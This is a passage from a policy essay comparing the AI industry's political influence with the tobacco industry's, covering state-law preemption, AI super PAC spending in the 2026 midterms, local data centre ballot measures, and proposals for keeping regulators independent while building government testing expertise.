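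Limits of this kind can be sensible, because a developer that has followed a strict rule has a fair claim to some protection, and unlimited liability might drive out small companies first. But the tobacco warnings show the danger of protecting companies in exchange for disclosure alone. The companies printed the label Congress required, then cited it for decades as proof that smokers knew the risk. An AI developer could use a published safety report in the same way, even if it described weak tests, unless someone independent had the power to reject the report.

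## Local laws, preemption and elections

Cigarette makers were losing to local governments while smokers were still losing in court and Congress was doing little. American towns began restricting smoking in restaurants, shops and offices in the 1970s, and hundreds had done so by the 1990s. The companies responded by persuading state legislatures to take that power away from towns. Part of the AI industry now wants Congress to take away states' power to regulate AI, and in 2026 it spent tens of millions of dollars on congressional elections.

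### Venue and salience

In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones explain how an industry can control a policy for decades and then lose it quickly. The industry relies on one friendly venue, such as a committee or agency, and on a favourable public image. Opponents who cannot win there look for another body with authority over the same subject. A hearing or lawsuit in the new venue attracts news coverage that damages the industry's image, and officials elsewhere see something to gain by taking up the issue.

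Nuclear power is one of their main examples. Its critics got little from the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated the industry, so they went to courts, state governments and other congressional committees. American utilities ordered their last reactors of that era in 1978, though rising costs would have stopped many plants anyway.

Many small venues help the side that needs to win in only some of them. Suppose an industry wins nine fights out of ten. It has a 90 per cent chance of stopping a rule in a single state capital, but across 100 cities it should expect to lose ten times. If the fights are independent, its chance of winning all 100 is $0.9^{100}$, or about 1 in 38,000. It also has to send lobbyists to 100 council meetings in towns where its opponents already live.

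Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) examines how France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands set their rules on hostile takeovers, a subject few voters follow. Managers of large companies mostly got the rules they wanted, whichever party governed, because legislators and journalists deferred to their expertise. Those advantages shrink when the public pays more attention, because a politician can then win votes by opposing business. Peltzman's model makes a similar prediction, but Culpepper explains which of an industry's advantages weaken.

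The two mechanisms often work together, because a fight in a new venue is one of the easiest ways to get public attention. An industry's best defence is to move the decision to a single distant venue while few people are paying attention.

### Smoking ordinances and the tobacco industry's response

California's anti-smoking campaigners lost statewide ballot initiatives in 1978 and 1980, when cigarette companies far outspent them, and then turned to cities. San Francisco restricted smoking in workplaces in 1983, the companies forced a public vote, and the ordinance survived by less than one percentage point. Victor Crawford, a former lobbyist for the Tobacco Institute, told the medical journal *JAMA* in 1995 that "We could never win at the local level." He explained that the campaigners might live next door to the mayor, and that councillors resented a big-time lobbyist from outside.

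Local rules also produced evidence about whether smoking bans hurt business. In 1987 Beverly Hills banned smoking in most restaurants. A restaurant association with tobacco industry backing said that business had fallen by 30 per cent, and the council soon weakened the ban. Glantz and Lisa Smith later checked sales tax records and found no such fall in Beverly Hills or the other cities they studied.

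In 1988 campaigners bypassed the state legislature, which had refused to raise the cigarette tax, and put Proposition 99 on the ballot. It added 25 cents to the existing tax of 10 cents a pack and reserved a fifth of the new revenue for anti-smoking education. The industry spent about $20 million against it, many times what supporters had, and 58 per cent of voters approved it. From 1990 the state used the education money for television advertisements that attacked the companies directly.

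After the vote, control of the money went back to legislators and the governor, whose decisions drew less public attention. In the early 1990s they moved much of the education budget to medical care, and health groups had to sue to recover some of it.

Philip Morris then tried its own initiative, Proposition 188, in 1994. The measure would have replaced local ordinances, and a stricter state law that was about to take effect, with a weaker statewide standard. The company's billboards promised tough restrictions. Health groups told voters that Philip Morris was paying for the billboards, and 71 per cent voted no.

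The industry did much better in state legislatures. Legislators were glad to support bans on sales to minors or requirements for non-smoking sections, and a typical bill combined one of these with a clause forbidding cities to pass stricter rules. By the end of 1998, the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention counted 30 states that preempted at least some local tobacco rules, and only Maine had repealed such a law.

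Reformers won more repeals in the next decade, and the number of states that stopped cities from restricting smoking in workplaces or restaurants fell from 18 at the end of 2000 to 12 at the end of 2010. Preemption of local rules on cigarette advertising and sales to minors hardly changed, perhaps because voters noticed smoke in a restaurant more than posters in a shop. Preemption delayed local action by a decade or more in many states but did not end it, and some preemption laws are still in force.

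### From a ten-year moratorium to a three-year bar

Most binding American rules on AI come from the states, including the California and New York laws on frontier models. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate's version tied a similar moratorium to federal broadband money. Republican governors, state attorneys general and child safety groups objected. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee negotiated a five-year compromise, abandoned it within days, and proposed removing the moratorium. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

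Few places in Congress attract less attention than a clause in a budget bill, but the Senate removed the moratorium once people noticed it. Fewer senators opposed it than the vote suggests, because its supporters had already given up. Even its main sponsor, Ted Cruz, voted to remove it.

By November Republicans were circulating new preemption language, according to Quinlan's *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025). Their leaders considered adding it to the annual defence bill, which passed without it. On 11 December President Trump instead signed an executive order telling the attorney general to create a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered onerous. States with laws on that list could lose some of their broadband money.

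A president cannot repeal a state law, so the order depends on judges, agencies using powers Congress has given them, or states backing down. The task force's best argument would be that a state law conflicts with a federal one, but Congress has passed few AI laws. It could also argue that one state's rules burden commerce in all the others. In 2023, the Supreme Court rejected a similar challenge to California's rules on how out-of-state farmers raise pigs for sale in California. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) has contested every federal preemption move since the order.

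Federal pressure can work without a lawsuit, though it failed in Utah. The White House pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator, to drop an AI transparency bill. Fiefia campaigned against AI super PACs and "tech oligarch" money and won his state Senate race in June 2026, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*.

That month Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would bar states for three years from passing or enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but they could still regulate how people use and deploy the models. California would lose its requirement that developers publish summaries of their training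 data, and part of a law on watermarking.

The draft would replace frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois with federal duties, which state attorneys general could help enforce. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish how it judges and manages catastrophic risks. The draft defines these as foreseeable and material risks of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or of more than $1 billion in property damage. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day.

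Congress did not act on the draft before the elections. In late September, it still seemed unlikely to respond to the dangers of AI, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026). Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027. They also flipped six governors' offices (Hendrix, *US Midterms Results Present 'Real Moment for Change'*, 2026), so states are likely to pass more AI laws too.

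President Trump can veto any federal bill, and an override needs two-thirds of each chamber. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach to AI Policy* (2026), published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono treats the veto as a reason to expect a light-touch federal law. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026), Smith thinks the patchwork of state laws will survive the midterms but that a federal standard is possible.

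AI companies want a single federal rule instead of a patchwork of state and local laws, so supporters of regulation in Congress can ask for strong duties in return. Those supporters would have had nothing to offer if the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws had passed.

### The case for one national rule

A developer trains one model and sells it everywhere. A California law on how companies develop models therefore affects customers in Ohio, who cannot vote on it. Separate state rules also multiply paperwork. If 20 states each required their own annual safety report, and each report cost $500,000, a developer would pay $10 million a year to describe the same model 20 times. The expense would be hardest on small developers.

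The federal government also has staff and information that states lack, including intelligence on foreign attempts to steal model weights, and only it can negotiate with other countries. The electricity industry is a good precedent, because Congress could control interstate holding companies that state commissions could not.

These arguments support a federal rule, but they support preempting state laws only where such a rule exists. The 2025 moratorium would have removed state laws without replacing them. State laws on frontier models also differ less than the word "patchwork" suggests, because New York's law largely overlaps with California's.

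The Obernolte-Trahan draft is a more serious offer. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that favours stronger AI safeguards, told Roll Call that it would turn the current floor for state action into a federal ceiling. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". By that test the draft does fairly well on frontier safety, where federal duties would replace state ones. It does worse on training data if it would end California's requirement without a federal equivalent.

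The draft's three-year limit is valuable because the industry would have to go back to Congress to keep its protection. Tobacco preemption had no end date, so its opponents had to win repeal in one state after another. But three years is a long time in AI, and during that time states could not respond to a new danger in how companies develop models. The revenue threshold would also miss a small developer that trained a dangerous model cheaply.

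### Two networks of super PACs

The AI industry copied its election strategy from cryptocurrency companies, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Kingpins Adopt Crypto’s Playbook in Bid to Get Allies Elected* (2026). The crypto industry spent $130 million on the 2024 elections, mostly through a super PAC called Fairshake. Fairshake ran ads supporting friendly candidates in both parties and opposing candidates who wanted stricter rules. The ads rarely mentioned crypto. Its biggest target, the Ohio senator Sherrod Brown, lost after the industry spent about $40 million against him.

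In 2025 Congress passed the industry's favoured law on stablecoins, digital tokens that companies peg to the dollar, and 18 Democratic senators voted for it. Fairshake's money probably made some of them more willing, but they also risked little by voting for it because few voters cared about stablecoins. Culpepper expects business to win under these conditions.

The first large AI super PAC, Leading the Future, started in August 2025. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. The PAC favors light regulation and one national standard.

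A rival network, Public First, supports stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave millions to a related non-profit on the condition that the money not be used for elections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the super PAC network $1 million. Both networks have one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans.

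Leading the Future reported $50.1 million in receipts for 2025 in its filings but said in early 2026 that it had raised more than $125 million, according to Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026). Announced totals can include promises and gifts received after the filing period, so spending is a better measure. According to White's *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (2026), AI super PACs of all kinds spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, while crypto groups spent $170.5 million across 100 seats.

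Like Fairshake, the AI groups tried not to draw attention to their issue. By spring, AI-linked super PACs had spent more than $2.8 million on at least seven congressional candidates in Texas. The Texas Tribune (2026) found that the PACs used names such as Defending Our Values PAC and ran advertisements that did not mention AI.

### The Bores primary

The exception was a Democratic primary for a safe House seat in Manhattan in June 2026. Leading the Future attacked Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's RAISE Act, and Public First defended him. He lost to another state legislator, Micah Lasher.

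Published totals for the spending range from about $18 million to more than $40 million. The lowest comes from *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026), published six days before the vote. WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026), an NPR story, gives two totals, one for the groups linked to OpenAI and Anthropic and one for all AI and technology groups.

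| Source | What the total covers | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues | Leading the Future against Bores (7.6) and Anthropic-backed groups for him (more than 10), to mid-June | about 18 |
| Sledge | the two networks, for and against | 21.3 |
| Sataua | Leading the Future (8.1) and Public First (about 15) | about 23 |
| WYSU | groups linked to OpenAI and Anthropic | more than 23 |
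| WYSU | all AI and technology groups | more than 29 |
| Sataua | all outside money in the race | more than 40 |

The totals differ mostly because they include different spending. Sataua's figures for the two networks add up to WYSU's total of about $23 million. You Can Push Back, a super PAC funded by the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen, spent another $3.3 million for Bores, and other technology groups presumably account for the remaining $3 million or so in WYSU's larger total. The $40 million must include at least $10 million from groups outside the technology industry. Sledge's figure comes from the same federal filings as WYSU's but is nearly $2 million lower, probably because they cover different committees or filing dates.

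The best estimate of the two networks' spending is therefore about $23 million. Nearly two-thirds of it supported Bores, and with Larsen's money his side outspent Leading the Future by more than two to one, so industry money did not simply overwhelm him.

His defeat still left a supporter of AI regulation in the race for Congress. Lasher had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act, campaigned on AI safety and backed a moratorium on new data centres, yet Leading the Future did not attack him. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that supports AI safety laws, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before the attacks and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. Calvin is on Bores's side, but Leading the Future did not claim credit for the result either.

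The attacks may still have frightened others. Molly White, who tracks the spending, told NPR that such groups mainly want to send a message to other candidates. Nobody can count the bills that legislators decided not to introduce. But legislators watching this race would also have seen that an author of an AI safety law could attract $18 million in support, and that a co-sponsor could win.

### What the money changed in November

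Leading the Future became cautious after June. Sledge found that only 5 per cent of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million unspent. OpenAI's Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

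The largest sum spent on a candidate in a close race was in South Carolina, where two super PACs spent $4.8 million (nearly $4.1 million by White's election-night count) supporting the Republican senator Darline Graham. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won by 51.1 per cent to 46.7.

White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, looked at the twelve competitive races that news organisations had called by the morning after the vote. Crypto and AI groups had backed the losing side in nine of them. They spent $74.7 million on the losing sides and $28.3 million on the winning ones.

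Those totals are weak evidence about AI money, because more than $64 million of the money spent on the losing side was crypto's spending in one race, against Sherrod Brown. Without that race, the two industries would have spent less on the losing side than on the winning side. Brown lost his seat in 2024, when crypto spent about $40 million against him, and won a seat in 2026, when it spent more than one and a half times as much. The change in the national mood between the two elections evidently mattered more than the money.

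The same caution applies to the industry's defeats. Democrats won almost everywhere in 2026, and billionaires with no particular interest in AI rules also lost expensive races on election night, as Gioino (2026) describes in *'This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics'*. Public First did no better than its rival where it backed Republicans in close House races. In Florida, it spent more than $850,000 on Scott Singer, who lost to a Democrat backed by Leading the Future. But in Colorado, it spent $600,000 against the Republican Gabe Evans, who lost.

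Victories in safe seats are even weaker evidence of influence. If a super PAC supports only candidates with a 95 per cent chance of winning, it will win about 95 per cent of its races even if its advertisements have no effect. In 2024 Stand With Crypto, an advocacy group linked to the crypto exchange Coinbase, endorsed 39 candidates, and forecasters had given 27 of them at least a 90 per cent chance of winning. White calls this a "back the winners" strategy, which buys or rewards loyalty and makes the industry look powerful.

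So the money probably changed few results, if any. It may have bought goodwill among members of Congress who were going to win anyway, and their votes on AI bills in 2027 will be better evidence of that than the election results. It also seems to have made AI a more prominent issue, the opposite of what Leading the Future needed. The attacks made Bores nationally known, and Andrews could criticize Graham over the donations.

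Chenoweth (2026), in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*, reported in August that super PACs on both sides of the regulation debate were also spending heavily on state races. Meta funds super PACs that aim to shape AI policy in Texas and California, according to WYSU, and Google and Meta both back another focused on California's legislature. A state legislative race costs far less than one for Congress, so this spending may have more effect and will get less attention.

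### Data centres on the ballot

On the same day, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, and data centres lost 40 of them. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists 21 in Ohio and seven in Illinois. Granville, Piqua and three other Ohio towns banned data centres outright, and four more banned those using over 25 megawatts. A Wisconsin community will require voters' approval for any development costing more than $450 million. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects.

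The results look more sweeping than they are, because some measures in Illinois and New Jersey were only advisory and measures tend to reach the ballot where opponents are already organised. Still, in a May Gallup poll, seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data centre in their own community, according to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026).

Newsweek also found that, by its own scorecard, 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost had records favourable to AI. The figure would be more informative if Newsweek had also given the share among Republicans who kept their seats. The party leans towards supporting data centres, so most losing Republicans would have had such records even if voters had ignored the subject.

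Local votes suit opponents of data centres for the reasons Baumgartner and Jones give. A town has authority over its land, the question is yes or no, and the people who would live beside the building can vote. The companies can build elsewhere, but they cannot easily lobby hundreds of towns. A state could still preempt the bans, as states did with smoking ordinances, and Ohio's legislature would be an obvious one for the companies to ask.

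### Whether the opposition extends to frontier models

Democrats have read the results as permission to act on AI generally. *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Senator Ed Markey promising technology executives a forest's worth of subpoenas. *The AI backlash needs a plan* (Newton, 2026) argues that the party has a mandate to rein in frontier labs as well as data centres. Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, also worries that Democrats will repeat the mistakes they made over social media.

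The evidence for such a mandate is mixed. In an NBC exit poll that Hendrix cites, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their choice for Congress. But the question combined the two, so it does not measure how many of them cared about the models themselves. Smith writes that AI was rarely the headline issue of the campaign, and Newton mentions anger about prices, the conflict with Iran and corruption.

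People's stated reasons for opposing data centres mostly concern the buildings. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, mentions energy bills, land use and local control. Mahoney's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) emphasises utility costs and pollution. A developer could meet all these complaints by paying for its own power and building in a desert, without making its models any safer. Politicians who decline to oppose a data centre can also still win elections. In Utah's June primary, Representative Blake Moore beat a challenger who had campaigned on the size and water demands of a proposed project that Moore declined to oppose.

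The tobacco campaign gives some reason to expect opposition to data centres to spread to other issues. Many people supported the first smoking ordinances simply because they disliked smoke in restaurants, and their groups later campaigned for taxes, advertising limits and lawsuits. But smoking bans also reduced smoking, so each local victory advanced the larger cause. Bans on data centres slow AI development only if they make computing power scarcer for the whole industry, and 40 towns are too few for that.

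In Newsweek's scorecard, Republicans and Democrats in Congress held similar average views on AI safety and regulation, and were far apart only on data centres. On its scale from 1 (sceptic) to 5 (booster), Republicans averaged 3.64 on data centres and Democrats 1.97. A bill on frontier models might therefore attract votes from both parties more easily than one on data centres, although it would have fewer angry voters behind it.

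That leaves supporters of frontier safety rules in the kind of position Culpepper describes. Voters may push Congress to act on AI, but the definitions, thresholds and tests will be settled in meetings attended by the companies but not the public. The companies could also offer to pay more for electricity in return for preemption of state safety laws. A member of Congress whose constituents mainly complain about their electricity bills might think that a good bargain.

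## Rules that keep industry at a distance, and expertise inside government

Companies have the most influence over decisions that few voters follow, so some reformers want to change how officials make those decisions. They would limit officials' contact with the industry, disclose any contact that remains, and give the government experts of its own. Each measure is weak without the others. Officials who know too little to write a rule will ask the companies for help, however strict the limits on meetings. Without rules on contact, companies can hire the government's experts or win them over.

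### What the tobacco treaty asks of governments

The fullest example is the World Health Organization (WHO) treaty on tobacco control, which took effect in 2005 and now has more than 180 members. The United States signed but never ratified it. Article 5.3 requires governments, within the limits of their own law, to protect their tobacco policies from the industry's "commercial and other vested interests". In 2008 the members agreed on how to put this into practice.

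WHO's *Guidelines for implementation of Article 5.3* start from the principle that the industry's interests and public health are in "fundamental and irreconcilable conflict". They therefore recommend that officials deal with tobacco companies only when "strictly necessary" for regulating them, do so in public where possible, and publish a record. Governments should reject draft laws written by the industry and voluntary codes offered in place of binding rules. Nobody who works for a tobacco company should sit on a body that sets tobacco policy. Officials should refuse gifts, sell any tobacco shares and tell their institution if they plan to take a job in the industry, though the guidelines do not recommend banning such jobs.

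The guidelines exclude the industry's advice, but they still ask governments to make companies regularly report figures on production, revenue, marketing and lobbying, and to punish those that supply false ones.

### How countries have applied it

Governments have done little of this. *Controlling corporate influence in health policy making?* (Fooks, Smith and colleagues, 2017) checked 155 countries against 24 of the recommendations and found that countries had carried out 16 per cent. Most of those measures were general rules on ethics or party funding, unrelated to the treaty. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because the study relied on countries' own patchy reports and could easily miss unwritten practice.

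New measures usually applied only to the health ministry. A tobacco company that cannot get a meeting there can go to the finance ministry, which wants tax revenue, or offer customs officials help against smuggling. Tobacco companies move to friendlier venues, as Baumgartner and Jones described reformers doing. *'That is a Ministry of Health thing'* reports that Ugandan officials in other departments widely regarded keeping the industry out as the health ministry's job.

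India has no national policy, but many of its states have adopted their own. For *Implementing the World Health Organization* (2026), Bhojani, Kapoor and colleagues held group discussions with 258 officials and campaigners in 17 of those states. In nine states, few people outside the health department knew that the rules existed. Only about 60 per cent of the states' oversight committees had ever done anything. Participants still thought that the rules had reduced visible interference and helped some agencies refuse the industry's money. Many participants worked on tobacco control and so had reason to think well of the rules. Hidden interference may not have fallen.

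Campaign groups also score governments from 0 to 100, with higher scores meaning more industry interference. *Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index 2025* (Assunta, 2025) reports that scores worsened in 46 countries and improved in 34. Only 14 of the 100 countries surveyed have a register of lobbyists, and the United States came third from last. The Philippine Department of Health copied the "strictly necessary" test into a memorandum for its officials, but the country's score worsened from 58 in 2021 to 70 in 2025, according to SunStar's *Health Justice says tobacco industry interference worsening* (2025).

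The best evidence that keeping the industry out matters is a correlation. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Association between Tobacco Industry Interference Index (TIII) and MPOWER measures*, compared 30 countries. Each extra ten points on the interference index was associated with a score about 0.9 points lower on a tobacco control scale that runs from 6 to 29. Another calculation in the study found a weaker link that could be due to chance. A government that wants to reduce smoking will probably both keep the companies out and pass strong laws, so keeping them out may not be what causes the strong laws.

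New Zealand fell from second place in the tobacco industry interference index in 2023 to 53rd in 2025, according to Scoop's *Health Coalition Aotearoa Slams Country’s Fall In Global Tobacco Industry Interference Ranking* (2025). The index's explanation, quoted by RNZ (2025), includes the new government's repeal of strong tobacco laws. If repealing a law counts as interference, some of the link between interference and weak laws comes from the scoring itself. The case also suggests that Article 5.3 does not restrain a government that wants to listen to the industry.

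Article 5.3 may do more for officials who want to say no to the industry, since a junior official who refuses a meeting can point to a treaty. Ralston, Bialous and Collin (2022), in *Firm foundation or neglected cornerstone?*, find that the article has led to wide acceptance that the industry has a conflict of interest, even though few governments have written detailed rules for managing that conflict.

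### Proposals for AI

Taken literally, the tobacco guidelines would forbid the voluntary safety accord that AI executives signed with President Trump in September 2026 and remove the heads of Meta and Nvidia from the White House's AI advisory council. But the guidelines are based on the premise that the product kills people when used as intended. AI has many uses that governments rightly want to encourage, so a near-total ban on cooperation would be hard to defend. The rules on gifts, shareholdings and published meetings depend only on the much weaker assumption that a regulated company's interests sometimes differ from the public's.

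Drawing on tobacco research, Birhane and colleagues call for separation between public and private interests and binding rules on contact between government and industry. They also want people involved in rule-making to declare conflicts of interest. In their sample of news articles, they found four cases of officials who held a stake in a company while in office, two in the United States and two in Britain. They accept that such safeguards are hard to introduce once capture is well advanced, and look to public campaigns to get them adopted.

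Wei and colleagues suggest narrower remedies, including disclosure of lobbyists' meetings, stricter limits on jobs after government, independent funding for researchers, and a way for civil society to take part before anyone drafts a bill. Most of their interviewees doubted that transparency would be enough. The European Commission already publishes its senior members' meetings with lobbyists, and campaigners used these records to work out that 77 per cent of the registered meetings on AI in 2023 were with industry. But publishing the meetings does not oblige commissioners to meet anyone else.

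Who pays for expertise also matters. Companies have helped fund some technical posts in government, including posts advising Congress. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that more technical expertise sometimes makes an office less likely to support the strictest rules. That may be because those rules were bad, or because of who paid the experts. Congress could cheaply rule out the second explanation by paying the experts itself.

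Cooling-off periods, which restrict the jobs officials may take after they leave, can make it harder to recruit experts. An engineer who could earn 600,000 dollars a year at an AI lab but takes a government job at 150,000 gives up 900,000 dollars over two years. If the government then bars the engineer from working for any lab for a year, and other jobs also pay 150,000, the loss rises to 1.35 million. A rule that lets the engineer return to a lab but not lobby former colleagues adds almost nothing to that loss. American law takes roughly this approach for senior officials, though it generally lets them advise their new employer behind the scenes. This approach seems better for technical staff, but a longer and broader ban would be worth the cost for the few officials who decide on licences or penalties.

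### Who gives regulators their evidence

When a US agency plans a rule, it usually has to invite written comments from the public and consider them. If AI companies dominated this process with technical material that nobody else could match, they would have a strong influence on what officials know. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested this on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI from ten federal agencies. They removed duplicates, mass mailings and comments under two pages from an initial 13,698 comments, leaving 2,664. They then used language models to extract every cited source and to help classify it.

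A business comment of typical length cited about four sources. Comments of the same length from trade associations cited 1.7 times as many, those from government bodies 2.2 times, civil society groups 2.3 times and universities 2.4 times. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses, which relied mostly on websites. Businesses were not unusual in citing themselves. Of the 779 commenters, 38 produced 55 per cent of all self-citations, and only ten of those 38 were businesses.

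Tran and colleagues conclude that companies do not gain an information advantage through public comments alone. That seems right, but counting citations misses the information that companies are best placed to give. A lab can describe how its own model behaved in a test without citing anybody. Some of the websites may also contain serious technical reports, and the count of self-citations probably misses more of them for websites than for journals.

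The study also doesn't measure whether the comments changed any rule. Earlier research it reviews found that businesses influence final rules more than other commenters do. The study also cites a 2026 analysis of 854 federal rules by Alexander Love, who found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Still, an agency that stopped meeting AI companies privately would keep receiving published research, because universities and campaigners already send it in.

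### Government institutes that test models

An agency cannot learn from comments what an unreleased model can do. Britain and the United States both set up institutes in November 2023 to find out by testing. Britain's, now called the AI Security Institute, had a budget of about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff by 2025. The American one, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, has been called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) since June 2025. Congress allowed it up to $10 million in 2024, roughly an eighth of the British institute's budget.

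The British institute's tests let officials check for themselves industry claims that safeguards were improving and that they were secure. The institute said in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 that it had found ways around the safeguards of every system it tested. But for two models released six months apart, the time an expert needed to get past the protections against biological misuse rose from about 10 minutes to more than seven hours.

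Both institutes began without legal power to demand access to a model. Companies had promised at Britain's AI summit in November 2023 to let governments test models before release, but Politico reported the following April that most leading labs had not yet done so for the British institute. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed access agreements with the American one. The two institutes then jointly tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. A company that dislikes an institute's findings could refuse access next time, and the institutes' staff must know this even if no company has ever threatened it.

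The kind of access matters as much as the date. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes a way to compare tests,

$$\text{weighted hours} = \sum_i h_i\,\iota_i\,\alpha_i,$$

where $h_i$ is the number of hours that tester $i$ spends on a model, $\iota_i$ is the tester's independence from the company and $\alpha_i$ is the depth of access. Mehta suggests an $\alpha$ of 1 for access to a model's internal workings and 0.2 for the ordinary public interface, and calls these numbers placeholders. On this scale, 1,000 hours by a fully independent institute through the public interface count as 200. If the lab's own testers have full access and an independence of 0.3, their 1,000 hours count as 300. With full access, the institute's hours would count as 1,000. Mehta notes that government evaluators often get less access than a lab's own testers, so an official test can sound more reassuring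 than it should.

The institutes also recruit from the labs. Britain's institute hired Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and the American one hired Paul Christiano, who had led a safety team at OpenAI. People from the labs know what to look for, and some left because they worried about safety. But they may share assumptions with former colleagues, and younger testers may want lab jobs later. Banning testers from owning shares in the companies they test seems essential, but the institutes would have far fewer people able to do the work if they couldn't hire from the labs.

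Expertise inside government also depends on who runs the government. Mehta describes how CAISI shifted in 2025 towards standards and innovation and concentrated its testing on cyber, biological and chemical risks. CAISI cannot require incident reports. The European Commission has stronger powers under the AI Act. It can demand documents and access to a general-purpose model, and can fine the developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide revenue. European officials therefore do not need a company's goodwill to examine its model, but the Commission still needs people who can make sense of what it receives.

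### Whether a distant regulator would be ignorant

The main objection to keeping AI companies at a distance is that they know things nobody else does. Their engineers see models months before release and can explain why a test is misleading, or why a threshold based on computing power will soon be out of date. Officials who refuse to listen could write an expensive rule that prevents no harm. Wei and colleagues similarly say that limits on moving between government and industry must leave room for officials to keep up with the technology.

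Much of this objection disappears if officials treat data and advice separately, as the tobacco guidelines do. A regulator needs to know which tests a lab ran, how long they took and what the results were. The law can require companies to supply this in writing, with penalties for false statements. Whether the results are bad enough to delay a release is a policy question, and the company's opinion on it deserves no special weight. If companies give that opinion in public comments, their rivals and critics can answer it.

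The reply works less well for AI than for tobacco, however. Scientists could study smokers without help from cigarette companies, so health ministries lost little by shutting the companies out. Much of the evidence about frontier models exists only inside the labs. Officials have to know enough to ask for the right things, because a company can answer every question truthfully without mentioning a test that nobody asked about.

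New products also give companies a reason to ask for meetings, and AI companies release them often. *Tobacco Industry Engagement in the House of Commons* discusses how tobacco companies' investment in e-cigarettes could bring them back into contact with policymakers.

Regulators therefore need some contact with people who build the models. Mehta suggests letting lab engineers rotate through government response groups and requiring them to step aside when their own employer's model comes up. This would give officials current knowledge, but the engineers could still protect the industry as a whole, so they should probably advise and not vote.

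*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) offers a different solution. Hadfield is an academic and Clark works at Anthropic. They argue that governments lack the technical ability to write detailed AI rules, while leaving the details to industry would hand political choices to people nobody elected. They propose that governments set the outcomes they want, license private regulators, and require companies to buy regulation from one of them. Competition would encourage the regulators to invent better methods.

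But a company would have an incentive to choose the most lenient regulator, as banks did when they chose which agencies would rate their mortgage securities before the 2008 crisis. Hadfield and Clark rely on governments to audit the private regulators and withdraw licences from those that miss the required outcomes. That works best where bad outcomes are frequent enough to count, such as fraudulent payments. A lenient regulator of catastrophic risks could have a perfect record for years. To catch it, the government would need much of the expertise it was trying to do without.

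### When the state itself is unchecked

A government that can resist AI companies can also misuse its power over them. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that many interests besides AI companies would try to sway a central regulator. Teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies have something to lose from AI, and might use safety rules to keep it out of their work. Rules on contact that covered only AI companies would miss this lobbying, so a register of meetings should include everyone who lobbies.

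Officials may also have interests of their own. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework under which the government would see top AI models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which it could not restore until 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, calls the result a licensing system in practice.

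The episode shows that a government can stop a frontier model within days, despite the company's money and lobbyists. It is much harder to say whether the government was right. There may have been a good security reason, but Anthropic had been in a dispute with the Pentagon earlier in the year, and outsiders cannot rule out retaliation. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the testing framework, according to The Information.

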